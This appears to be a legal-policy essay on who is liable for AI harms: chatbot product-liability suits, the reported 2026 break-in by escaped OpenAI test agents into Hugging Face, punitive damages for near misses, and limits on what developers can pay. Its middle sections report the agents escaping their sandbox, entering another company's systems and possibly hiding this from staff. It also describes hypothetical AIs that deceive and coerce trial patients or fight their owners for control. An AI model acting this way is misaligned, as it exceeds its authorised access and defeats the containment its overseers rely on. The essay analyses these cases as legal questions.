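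A failure-to-warn claim would do little to help the railway families. To prevent harm, a warning has to reach someone who would act on it. The terrorist already knew that the gas was dangerous, and the people in the station never saw the chatbot. The claim fits better when a parent sues over harm to a child, because a warning might have led the parent to take the child's phone away.

A product liability claim can succeed only if the court accepts that the model is a product. Judges have long distinguished physical goods from the ideas they carry. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. Chemical instructions from a chatbot are similar to those contents, so the victims' families would do better to base their claim on the lack of a safety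 filter than on the instructions themselves.

### What the courts have decided so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* led to the first important ruling. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company, its founders and Google in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to go ahead. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Rinkerman). She also allowed the failure-to-warn claim, because Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers.

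The judge also allowed claims against Google, partly as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the app used Google's technology and models. The same reasoning could apply to the developer if the terrorist had used another company's service built on the developer's model. But Judge Conway decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The parties settled in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

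Other courts disagree about what separates a product from a service. National Law Review contrasts a California judge who called Facebook "more akin to a service" with a federal judge who examined each of a platform's functions separately. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, while Joshi's lawyers say the company has described it as a product.

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The plaintiffs who petitioned for coordination allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to foster dependence, for example by having it flatter users and remember intimate details. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports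 that in one of the cases, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. His parents might argue that the earlier version was a safer alternative design.

The February order set out how the courts would manage the cases and paused them until a judge was assigned to coordinate them. It did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. More cases have followed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who still do not know whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

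Most of those cases concern users who harmed themselves, so they will not settle the terrorist problem. A few involve people attacked by a user. One of the twelve was brought by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In a parallel federal case, OpenAI failed to get the claims dismissed or paused, but its motion relied on the overlap with the state case, so the result is weak evidence of who should win (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In Florida, Reese Gourley, who survived the university shooting, sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Joshi's case may give the earliest answer on third-party crime. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss it, and no ruling appears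 to have been published by early December 2026.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. The complaint refers to the university shooting and to the murder of two graduate students in 2026, but the state can prove deception without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A victory might therefore change how OpenAI advertises and designs ChatGPT without settling the causation question. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Counting the eight suits from October, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims, and they could reach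 different conclusions.

### Free speech and Section 230

Developers have two further defences that could end a case early. One is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including some lawsuits. Judge Conway let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The Associated Press (2025) described that conclusion as holding "at least for now". FIRE, a free-speech group, filed a brief in June 2025 supporting an early appeal, but the judge refused to allow one. The same dispute has reached Joshi's case, as Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

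Speech that helps someone commit a crime has less First Amendment protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims over content that other people provide, so a victim usually cannot sue a social network over a user's post. The defence looks weaker for a chatbot because it writes its own answers, although a developer could argue that the model merely rearranges what others wrote. Joshi's lawyers thought the defence likely enough to be raised that they argued against it in their original complaint.

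### The element most likely to defeat the families

The railway families would probably lose on factual cause. They would have to show what the dead perpetrator would have done if one company had been more careful, when several other companies offered similar models. Proximate cause is the more obvious obstacle, and a judge who followed the Oklahoma City decision could dismiss the case before the families saw any logs. But developers' own tests and warnings have made it increasingly hard to call this kind of crime unforeseeable, while nothing comparable has made factual cause easier to prove.

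The product claim has the same problem, since the families must show that the safer design would have prevented the deaths. Strict liability would make this a little easier, because they would instead have to show that the deaths would not have happened if the company had never released the model, but few judges seem likely to apply that doctrine to a customer's crime. The families would have the best chance if records showed that the customer kept failing, tried other models without success, and succeeded only after this one told him what he was doing wrong.

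## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems?

When an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for, there is no criminal between the developer and the victim, and the harm clearly would not have happened without the developer's system. The victim therefore avoids the problem most likely to defeat the families in the railway case. But the main laws against computer break-ins apply only to people who knew or intended what they were doing. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the first serious test of how those laws apply to AI agents.

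### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them, to measure their true ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hundreds of agents left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test answers. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

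Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent one.

The known damage is small. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint which says the agents obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, including credentials for its live service. In July it was still unclear whether they had taken customers' data. Nobody appears to have been physically hurt, and neither company seems to have published a figure for the cost.

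### Did OpenAI know?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Its main claim is under section 502 of California's Penal Code, which prohibits "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST does not have to show that OpenAI's staff carried out the break-in themselves, but it must show that the company acted knowingly.

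LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A person is wilfully blind if they believe something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. The best evidence for this may be LASST's claim that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July, resumed testing on 7 July, and lost control of the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems on 10 and 11 July.

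If engineers understood on 5 July that agents could escape, and restarted the test without checking whether they still could, a court might call that wilful blindness. If the engineers thought they had fixed the problem, they were at most careless, and carelessness does not violate section 502. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The court would also have to decide how specific the knowledge must be, because knowing that agents might escape is different from knowing that they would enter a particular company's computers.

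LASST also argues that the agents themselves acted knowingly, citing METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The law usually treats what employees learn at work as known to their employer, but a model is neither an employee nor a legal person. If a court still treated an agent's reasoning as its developer's knowledge, the developer could be liable for a break-in that no human at the company knew about, which would bring section 502 close to strict liability for autonomous hacking.

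### The defence that the AI acted alone

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount. The airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot said, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became section 1714.46, cites the decision as an example of the principle the bill would write into law.

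But the section gives LASST only limited help, because LASST must still prove knowledge. The committee wrote that the bill did not change the basis for liability or impose strict liability. It only removed a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California. A defendant who cannot blame the AI agent can still argue that they did not know it would break into another company's systems.

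The section could matter more in a negligence case, where a developer might claim that an agent's unpredictable decision broke the chain of causation, much as a deliberate crime can. The committee's analysis suggests that legislators wanted to block this argument, but the final statute lets defendants present other evidence about causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could not argue that its agents acted on their own, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to attack Hugging Face. Judges will have to decide how to distinguish these two arguments.

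### A court order instead of damages

Only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue directly for damages under section 502. LASST does not own Hugging Face's computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it violates some other law. LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices are unfair in themselves, because they leave other people to bear the consequences of the company's unsafe decisions. This second argument could survive even if LASST cannot prove knowledge, but California courts have never settled on one definition of "unfair".

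Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, other organisations and the public about the incident. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count as such a loss, in a case brought by a doctors' association that had responded to an insurer's policy. But the time must serve a mission the organisation already had, and time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI will probably dispute whether LASST's hours meet these two conditions.

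LASST's decision to sue under the Unfair Competition Law also explains why it does not seek damages. Under that law, a private plaintiff can recover money the defendant took from it, but not compensation for other losses, and OpenAI took no money from LASST. LASST instead seeks an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents.

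Injunctions and damages deter break-ins differently. If a break-in cost its victim $10 million, a damages award would make the developer pay that amount, and other developers would expect the same. With an injunction, the developer pays only its legal fees and for any changes it has to make, so a first break-in costs it little. But a court can order changes before anyone suffers serious harm, and can punish a company that disobeys. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The order he seeks repeats the word "knowingly", though, so after another break-in the parties could again argue about what OpenAI knew.

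OpenAI calls LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

### California's own lawsuit

California does not have to show that it lost money. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the preceding weeks, that agents had already escaped.

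Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the risky parts of its business. The penalties alone might be small. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) puts them at $2,500 for each proven violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part as a separate violation, the total would be $1.75 million. The public nuisance claim could cost OpenAI far more. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a public nuisance judgment that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. But that paint was already in the homes, whereas most of the harm Bonta fears has not happened.

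OpenAI responded that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models. Pointing to other developers is a weak defence to a claim of carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless. The disclosures also make the next attack easier to foresee.

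Four other nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law and asked for a ban on developing any model more capable than those the companies already had. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the order they want will be considerably harder to justify. That seems right, because the ban would require a judge to decide how fast a whole industry should advance, while an order telling one company to secure its test environment would not.

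### What Hugging Face would have to prove

Hugging Face could sue directly under section 502 if it suffered damage or loss. Its compensation could include the cost of checking whether the agents had altered its systems. Like LASST, it would have to prove knowledge, but it would not have to show that it had diverted staff to a public campaign.

Federal law would be harder to use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. A claim over a break-in like this one would generally require intentional access, and the Act bars lawsuits over negligent software design. OpenAI would argue that a poorly secured test is much closer to negligent design than to hacking.

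Negligence looks more promising because it does not require knowledge or intent. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have isolated the test environment properly, monitored the test more closely, or paused for longer after 5 July. Causation would also be simple to show, since nobody suggests that the same break-in would have happened without OpenAI's test. The main obstacle is the rule against recovering purely economic losses. Hugging Face would probably have to persuade the court that interference with its servers and data counts as damage to property, or that the rule should not protect a company that broke into its systems.

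The incident also resembles the Alaskan explosives case, in which the owners of stored explosives were strictly liable after thieves set them off. OpenAI likewise possessed the dangerous models and lost control of them. But OpenAI could reply that careful isolation would have prevented the harm, and that the activity was therefore not abnormally dangerous. The third *Restatement* also limits this form of strict liability to physical harm, so Hugging Face would have a much stronger argument if the agents had, for example, shut down a hospital.

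Whitmer told WIRED that LASST acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. He attributed Hugging Face's inaction to unspecified "structural reasons". A company that hosts AI models may see little benefit in suing a leading AI developer over a modest loss.

Developers cannot be sure how a court would decide such a case. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

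### Why criminal law fits badly

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had intentionally carried out the same attack. He said it would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion, but in the hypothetical case a human would have intended it.

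Prosecutors cannot charge a model, because it is not a legal person. To convict OpenAI of hacking, they would normally have to prove that at least one employee committed the crime while working for the company. But the engineers meant to run a test inside OpenAI's own network. Even the federal offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access to someone else's computer, so proving that the engineers were extremely reckless would not be enough.

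Courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew to establish what their company knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court used this reasoning to uphold a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash transactions. The same reasoning might help show a company's knowledge if one engineer knew that agents had escaped and another restarted the test. But adding their knowledge together does not show that either engineer intended a break-in.

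Legislators could create a crime that does not require intent. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. A similar offence for AI might make executives work harder to contain AI agents, but it could also discourage them from reporting escapes.

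### Did OpenAI have to report the incident?

California's frontier-AI law requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. KQED concludes that the law did not cover this incident, because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

This may be too generous to OpenAI. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. The deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. If the agents hid their activities from OpenAI's staff, a regulator could argue that the exclusion for such tests did not apply. Even so, a report would have gone to the state, not to the public.

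### What would change in a larger accident

The Hugging Face case was unusually easy in several ways. OpenAI identified itself as the responsible company, could afford to pay for the damage, and published a detailed account. However, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, while OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

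OpenAI's openness also helped the people suing it, because much of LASST's complaint comes from the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. Ramakrishnan worries that this kind of consequence will discourage developers from disclosing accidents. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents had attacked it. A developer would have more to lose by disclosing a worse accident.

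The incident is also close to a clear example of a near miss, since the same containment failure could have let agents into a power company's systems. But Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses depends on a victim who sues for damages, and Hugging Face has not. If companies that suffer near misses prefer to stay on good terms with AI developers, courts will have few chances to award those damages.

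A larger accident would also leave more victims unable to recover their losses. Suppose escaped agents disabled a payment company for three days, and 100,000 shops lost $3,000 each. The payment company could try to recover the cost of restoring its systems. But the shops would have lost $300 million without any damage to their own property, so most of them would probably get nothing from the developer, even if it was rich and freely admitted responsibility. If the same agents cut the power to a hospital and patients died, the patients' families could bring ordinary negligence claims, and there would be no terrorist to share the blame.

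## What if the damage exceeds everything the developer owns?

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens deterrence. In its simplest example, a person with $30,000 might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because they can lose no more than that. Shavell applied the same reasoning to an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear power plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

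In the running example, a precaution costing $50 million a year would remove a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of $1 trillion in harm. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion. Without the precaution, its expected liability is therefore $10 million a year, although the expected harm is $100 million. Even a developer that understands the risk perfectly may skip the precaution, because doing so saves it an expected $40 million a year.

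The developer has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose better containment would reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion. That would be worth $80 million a year to society and nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way. As Weil argues in Noema, once compensation would bankrupt a company, further harm no longer affects its finances.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a different precaution costs $40 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it would halve the developer's expected liability, which saves more than $40 million a year only if the developer is worth over $800 billion. Under negligence, taking the precaution would free the developer from liability, so it pays for any developer worth over $400 billion. This weighs against strict liability, which Weil prefers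 for other reasons. But neither rule would give a developer worth $100 billion a financial reason to take the precaution.

### What would be left for the victims

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts, even after a trillion-dollar disaster. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a shareholder pay, usually a parent company that has abused its separation from a subsidiary. They are unlikely to do this to ordinary investors in a large developer. Shavell lists veil-piercing among the possible remedies because an owner with more to lose has reason to control what the company does.

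Another of Shavell's remedies is to require a minimum level of assets. He points out that this would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. In the running example, many developers could afford the expected harm of $100 million a year, but hardly any company has $1 trillion.

In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on specific property usually get paid first, and accident victims share what remains with the other creditors. That may be much less than the company was worth before the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that the assets of AI startups consist mostly of algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a company there could lose much of its value within weeks if its staff leave.

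Weil calls harm "practically non-compensable" if it causes human extinction, destroys the legal system, or is too large for a company and its insurers to pay for. He told the AXRP podcast that killing a million people would be enough to meet this description. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would put the loss at about $10 trillion.

### Could today's developers pay?

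*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether AI developers could have paid a $20 billion liability in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt unless their investors put in more money after the disaster.

Neither company was profitable at the time. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and, by one estimate, lost $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year when the article was written. A $20 billion bill would have been several times either company's annual revenue. Both companies have grown a great deal since, so they might find it easier to raise the money now, but only if investors still believed in the business after a disaster. If either company went bankrupt, suppliers with long-term contracts could also claim compensation,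 which would reduce the victims' share.

Alphabet's shares were worth trillions in 2025, so it might be able to pay for a $1 trillion loss if they kept their value after the disaster. But no company could pay for a severe pandemic. An article on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Under the same article's proposal, all frontier developers would be jointly liable for whatever the responsible company cannot pay. If the other developers could cover the missing $900 billion in the running example, they would face $90 million a year in expected costs from the first developer's model, and would have good reason to demand the $50 million precaution. But they would need access to a competitor's laboratory to know whether it had complied. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could also still pay less than a third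 of the cost of another pandemic like COVID-19.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* doubts that ability to pay matters as much as economists assume. Shavell's model counts only the assets a company has now, and leaves out its future profits and whatever else its leaders care about. The article doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. The race for market share may well influence them more. But those figures apply to accidents that cost tens of billions. After a trillion-dollar accident, the developer in the running example would leave nine-tenths of the damages unpaid, and a regulator could hardly ignore so large a gap.

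### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed awarding punitive damages after near misses, to collect in advance the liability that a developer could not pay after a catastrophe. He was still defending the idea in a Harvard talk in February 2026 (Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026).

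Weil's usual illustration is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The company that deployed the system did not want this, and could not have been sure beforehand that a system willing to deceive people would do no greater harm.

The size of the award follows from the aim that developers should expect to pay for all the harm they risk. Let P be the yearly probability of the catastrophe, L the loss that nobody could compensate, and q the yearly probability that a near miss reaches court. The developer's expected punitive damages are q multiplied by the award. These should equal the expected harm, P × L. The award must therefore be:

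award = (P × L) / q

In the running example, P × L is $100 million. If the chance that a near miss reaches court is 1 per cent a year, the award is $10 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can pay that, so it now has reason to spend $50 million a year on the precaution. (If victims of the catastrophe itself could still collect the developer's $100 billion, the award should be a tenth lower.) But if the chance is only 0.05 per cent, the award is $200 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again.

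The limit for this developer is 0.1 per cent, where the award equals its entire worth and a near miss that reaches court is ten times as likely as the catastrophe. In general, the ratio of near misses to catastrophes must be at least the ratio of the loss to the developer's assets. For a $16 trillion pandemic, that would be 160 to 1.

It is much harder to make a developer pay for the risk of extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction comes to $80 billion. The award for a near miss would be that sum divided by the chance that the near miss reaches court. A developer worth $100 billion could pay it only if that chance were at least 80 per cent. At 1 per cent, the award would be $8 trillion. The proposal therefore works best for catastrophes that would cost around a trillion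 dollars and have fairly common near misses. It works much less well for extinction risk, which partly motivated it.

### Which small accidents should count

A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy has done some harm, but preventing such mistakes would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil would therefore attach more punitive damages to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives each plaintiff this share, S:

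S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, which is $100 million in the running example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of this elasticity across all the compensable harms.

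Suppose half of a developer's expected compensable harm comes from agents that escape their test environments, with an elasticity of 1, and half from bad medical advice, with an elasticity of 0.2, for an average of 0.6. For each dollar of injury, the victim of an escaped agent would get five times as much in punitive damages as the victim of bad advice, so the developer would have a stronger reason to work on containment than on its medical advice.

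The formula gives the simple result if CT means harm expected in advance. A near miss that does $50 million of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of reaching court then adds $500,000 to CT. If it happens, CP is $50 million, or 100 times CT, and the award is $10 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT only requires measuring the harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CP and CT are both $50 million and the award is only $100 million. The developer would expect to pay $1 million a year, so it would skip the precaution.

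His August 2024 article has the same gap. In its example, 100 patients in a clinical trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil multiplies that chance by the $1 trillion to get $2 billion, or $20 million for each patient. If there was only a 10 per cent chance of the lawsuit, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award should have been $20 billion.

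### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this requirement, because a developer can create an enormous risk even if it is careful or only slightly careless. He told AXRP that courts were unlikely to agree. In the 1990s, Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky argued that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, regardless of state of mind, but courts did not adopt their approach. A state legislature could change the requirement.

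The US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive awards violate the defendant's constitutional right to due process, so no state legislature can allow them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial, as it is when a near miss does $50 million of damage and leads to a $10 billion punitive award. At nine to one, the jury in the near-miss case could add only $450 million, and a developer with a 1 per cent annual chance of paying that would expect to pay $4.5 million a year.

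Weil observes that some precedents support punitive damages many times larger than the actual damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award where the actual damages were $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that includes nearly everyone who would have died in the averted catastrophe.

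Weil replies that a statute would give developers fair warning of the penalty, which is one of the purposes of due process. That seems right, but fair warning does not resolve the problem raised by *Philip Morris*. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that the change would affect all of tort law. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the change to AI. They could also direct much of the money to the public, for example through the AI safety fund that Weil (2024) suggests. But if the state collected the money as a fine, developers could invoke the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines.

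### Asking a jury to price a tiny probability

The jury would have to estimate how much risk a reasonable developer would have seen before releasing the system. Weil expects each side to call experts, as in other technical cases. He suggests that one set of tests could estimate whether the model was able to cause a catastrophe by a particular route, and another how likely it was to take that route. Adding up the risks from each route would give a minimum figure for the total risk, since the testers might have missed some routes.

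Weil accepts that juries would often be wrong, but argues that their errors would matter little if they were not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. That condition is hard to meet when estimates differ by factors of ten. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but half of all juries put it at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 100,000. With a 1 per cent chance of a near miss, the first group would award $100 billion and the second $1 billion. The average is just over $50 billion, about five times the correct amount of $10 billion, even though both groups are wrong by a factor of ten.

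Trout likewise expects such estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. He thinks developers might find a strong legal team a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. This is a good answer about the chance of catastrophe. But a jury, unlike a regulator, would also have to estimate the chance of a near-miss lawsuit, and an error there changes the award just as much.

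The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that would leave juries less discretion. In *Foom Liability*, he considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasoned that so specific a disaster probably has many near misses, and that developers who feared paying for those would also work to prevent the disaster. He would impose strict liability and set the damages, D, like this:

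D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to it: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others. Legislators would choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. If M were $10 million and F were 3, an accident that did $50 million of harm would cost the developer $1.6 billion with three conditions and about $44 billion with six.

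Hanson's formula doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said he could see it helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Weil objects that the multiplier is arbitrary, that the eight conditions should not all count equally, and that many of them are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide, for example, whether a system was really improving itself. Weil would accept a fixed formula in a statute if it tracked the risk well and juries could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think anyone has found one.

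### Near misses that never reach court

Both proposals depend on near misses that lead to lawsuits. Someone must suffer harm, discover which system caused it, and sue. Hugging Face was harmed by the break-in and knows which system caused it, but has not sued. A terrorist plot that fails because the chatbot's instructions were wrong may injure nobody, so there would be no plaintiff. Misuse could therefore cause many near misses that lead to very few damages awards.

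Weil told AXRP he worried that developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. His formula gives some protection, because the award rises as near misses become rarer, which keeps the developer's expected punitive damages the same. But that protection ends when the award reaches everything the developer owns. If the developer worth $100 billion reduced the chance of a near-miss lawsuit from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, its expected punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $50 million a year. At 0.01 per cent they would be $10 million, even though the catastrophe would be as likely as before.

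A company could avoid liability by hiding an accident instead of preventing it, and hiding it might cost less. If a $50 million accident could lead to a $10 billion award, the company would have a powerful reason not to investigate. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, partly because it discourages developers from looking for harm, and the prospect of such large awards strengthens that argument. A legal duty to report accidents would help, if regulators could detect the companies that broke it.

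The most dangerous systems might give no warning. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system might still try to seize control and fail, or pursue a narrow goal without caring whether anyone caught it. He said a similar model might also fail visibly, even if this one did not. He added that liability could deter developers without a near miss ever happening, as long as they thought one was likely. But he conceded that he did not know how often catastrophes would come without near misses, and that governments would need other policies for those cases.

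Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for the estimated risk before they train a model, which amounts to the tax on risk that Weil rejects. The developer would pay it even if no one sued. Someone would still have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 chance, but an error would change an annual fee by millions of dollars rather than a single award by billions.

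## How does the law pay for nuclear, vaccine, rocket-launch and oil-spill accidents?

Congress has set different rules for nuclear power, vaccines, rocket launches and offshore oil on who pays for accidents that could cost more than the responsible company owns or can insure. Proposals for AI borrow mostly from the nuclear scheme, but the other three solve some problems that it does not.

### Nuclear power

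In the 1950s, American insurers would provide at most $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless it limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the combined $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts this history.

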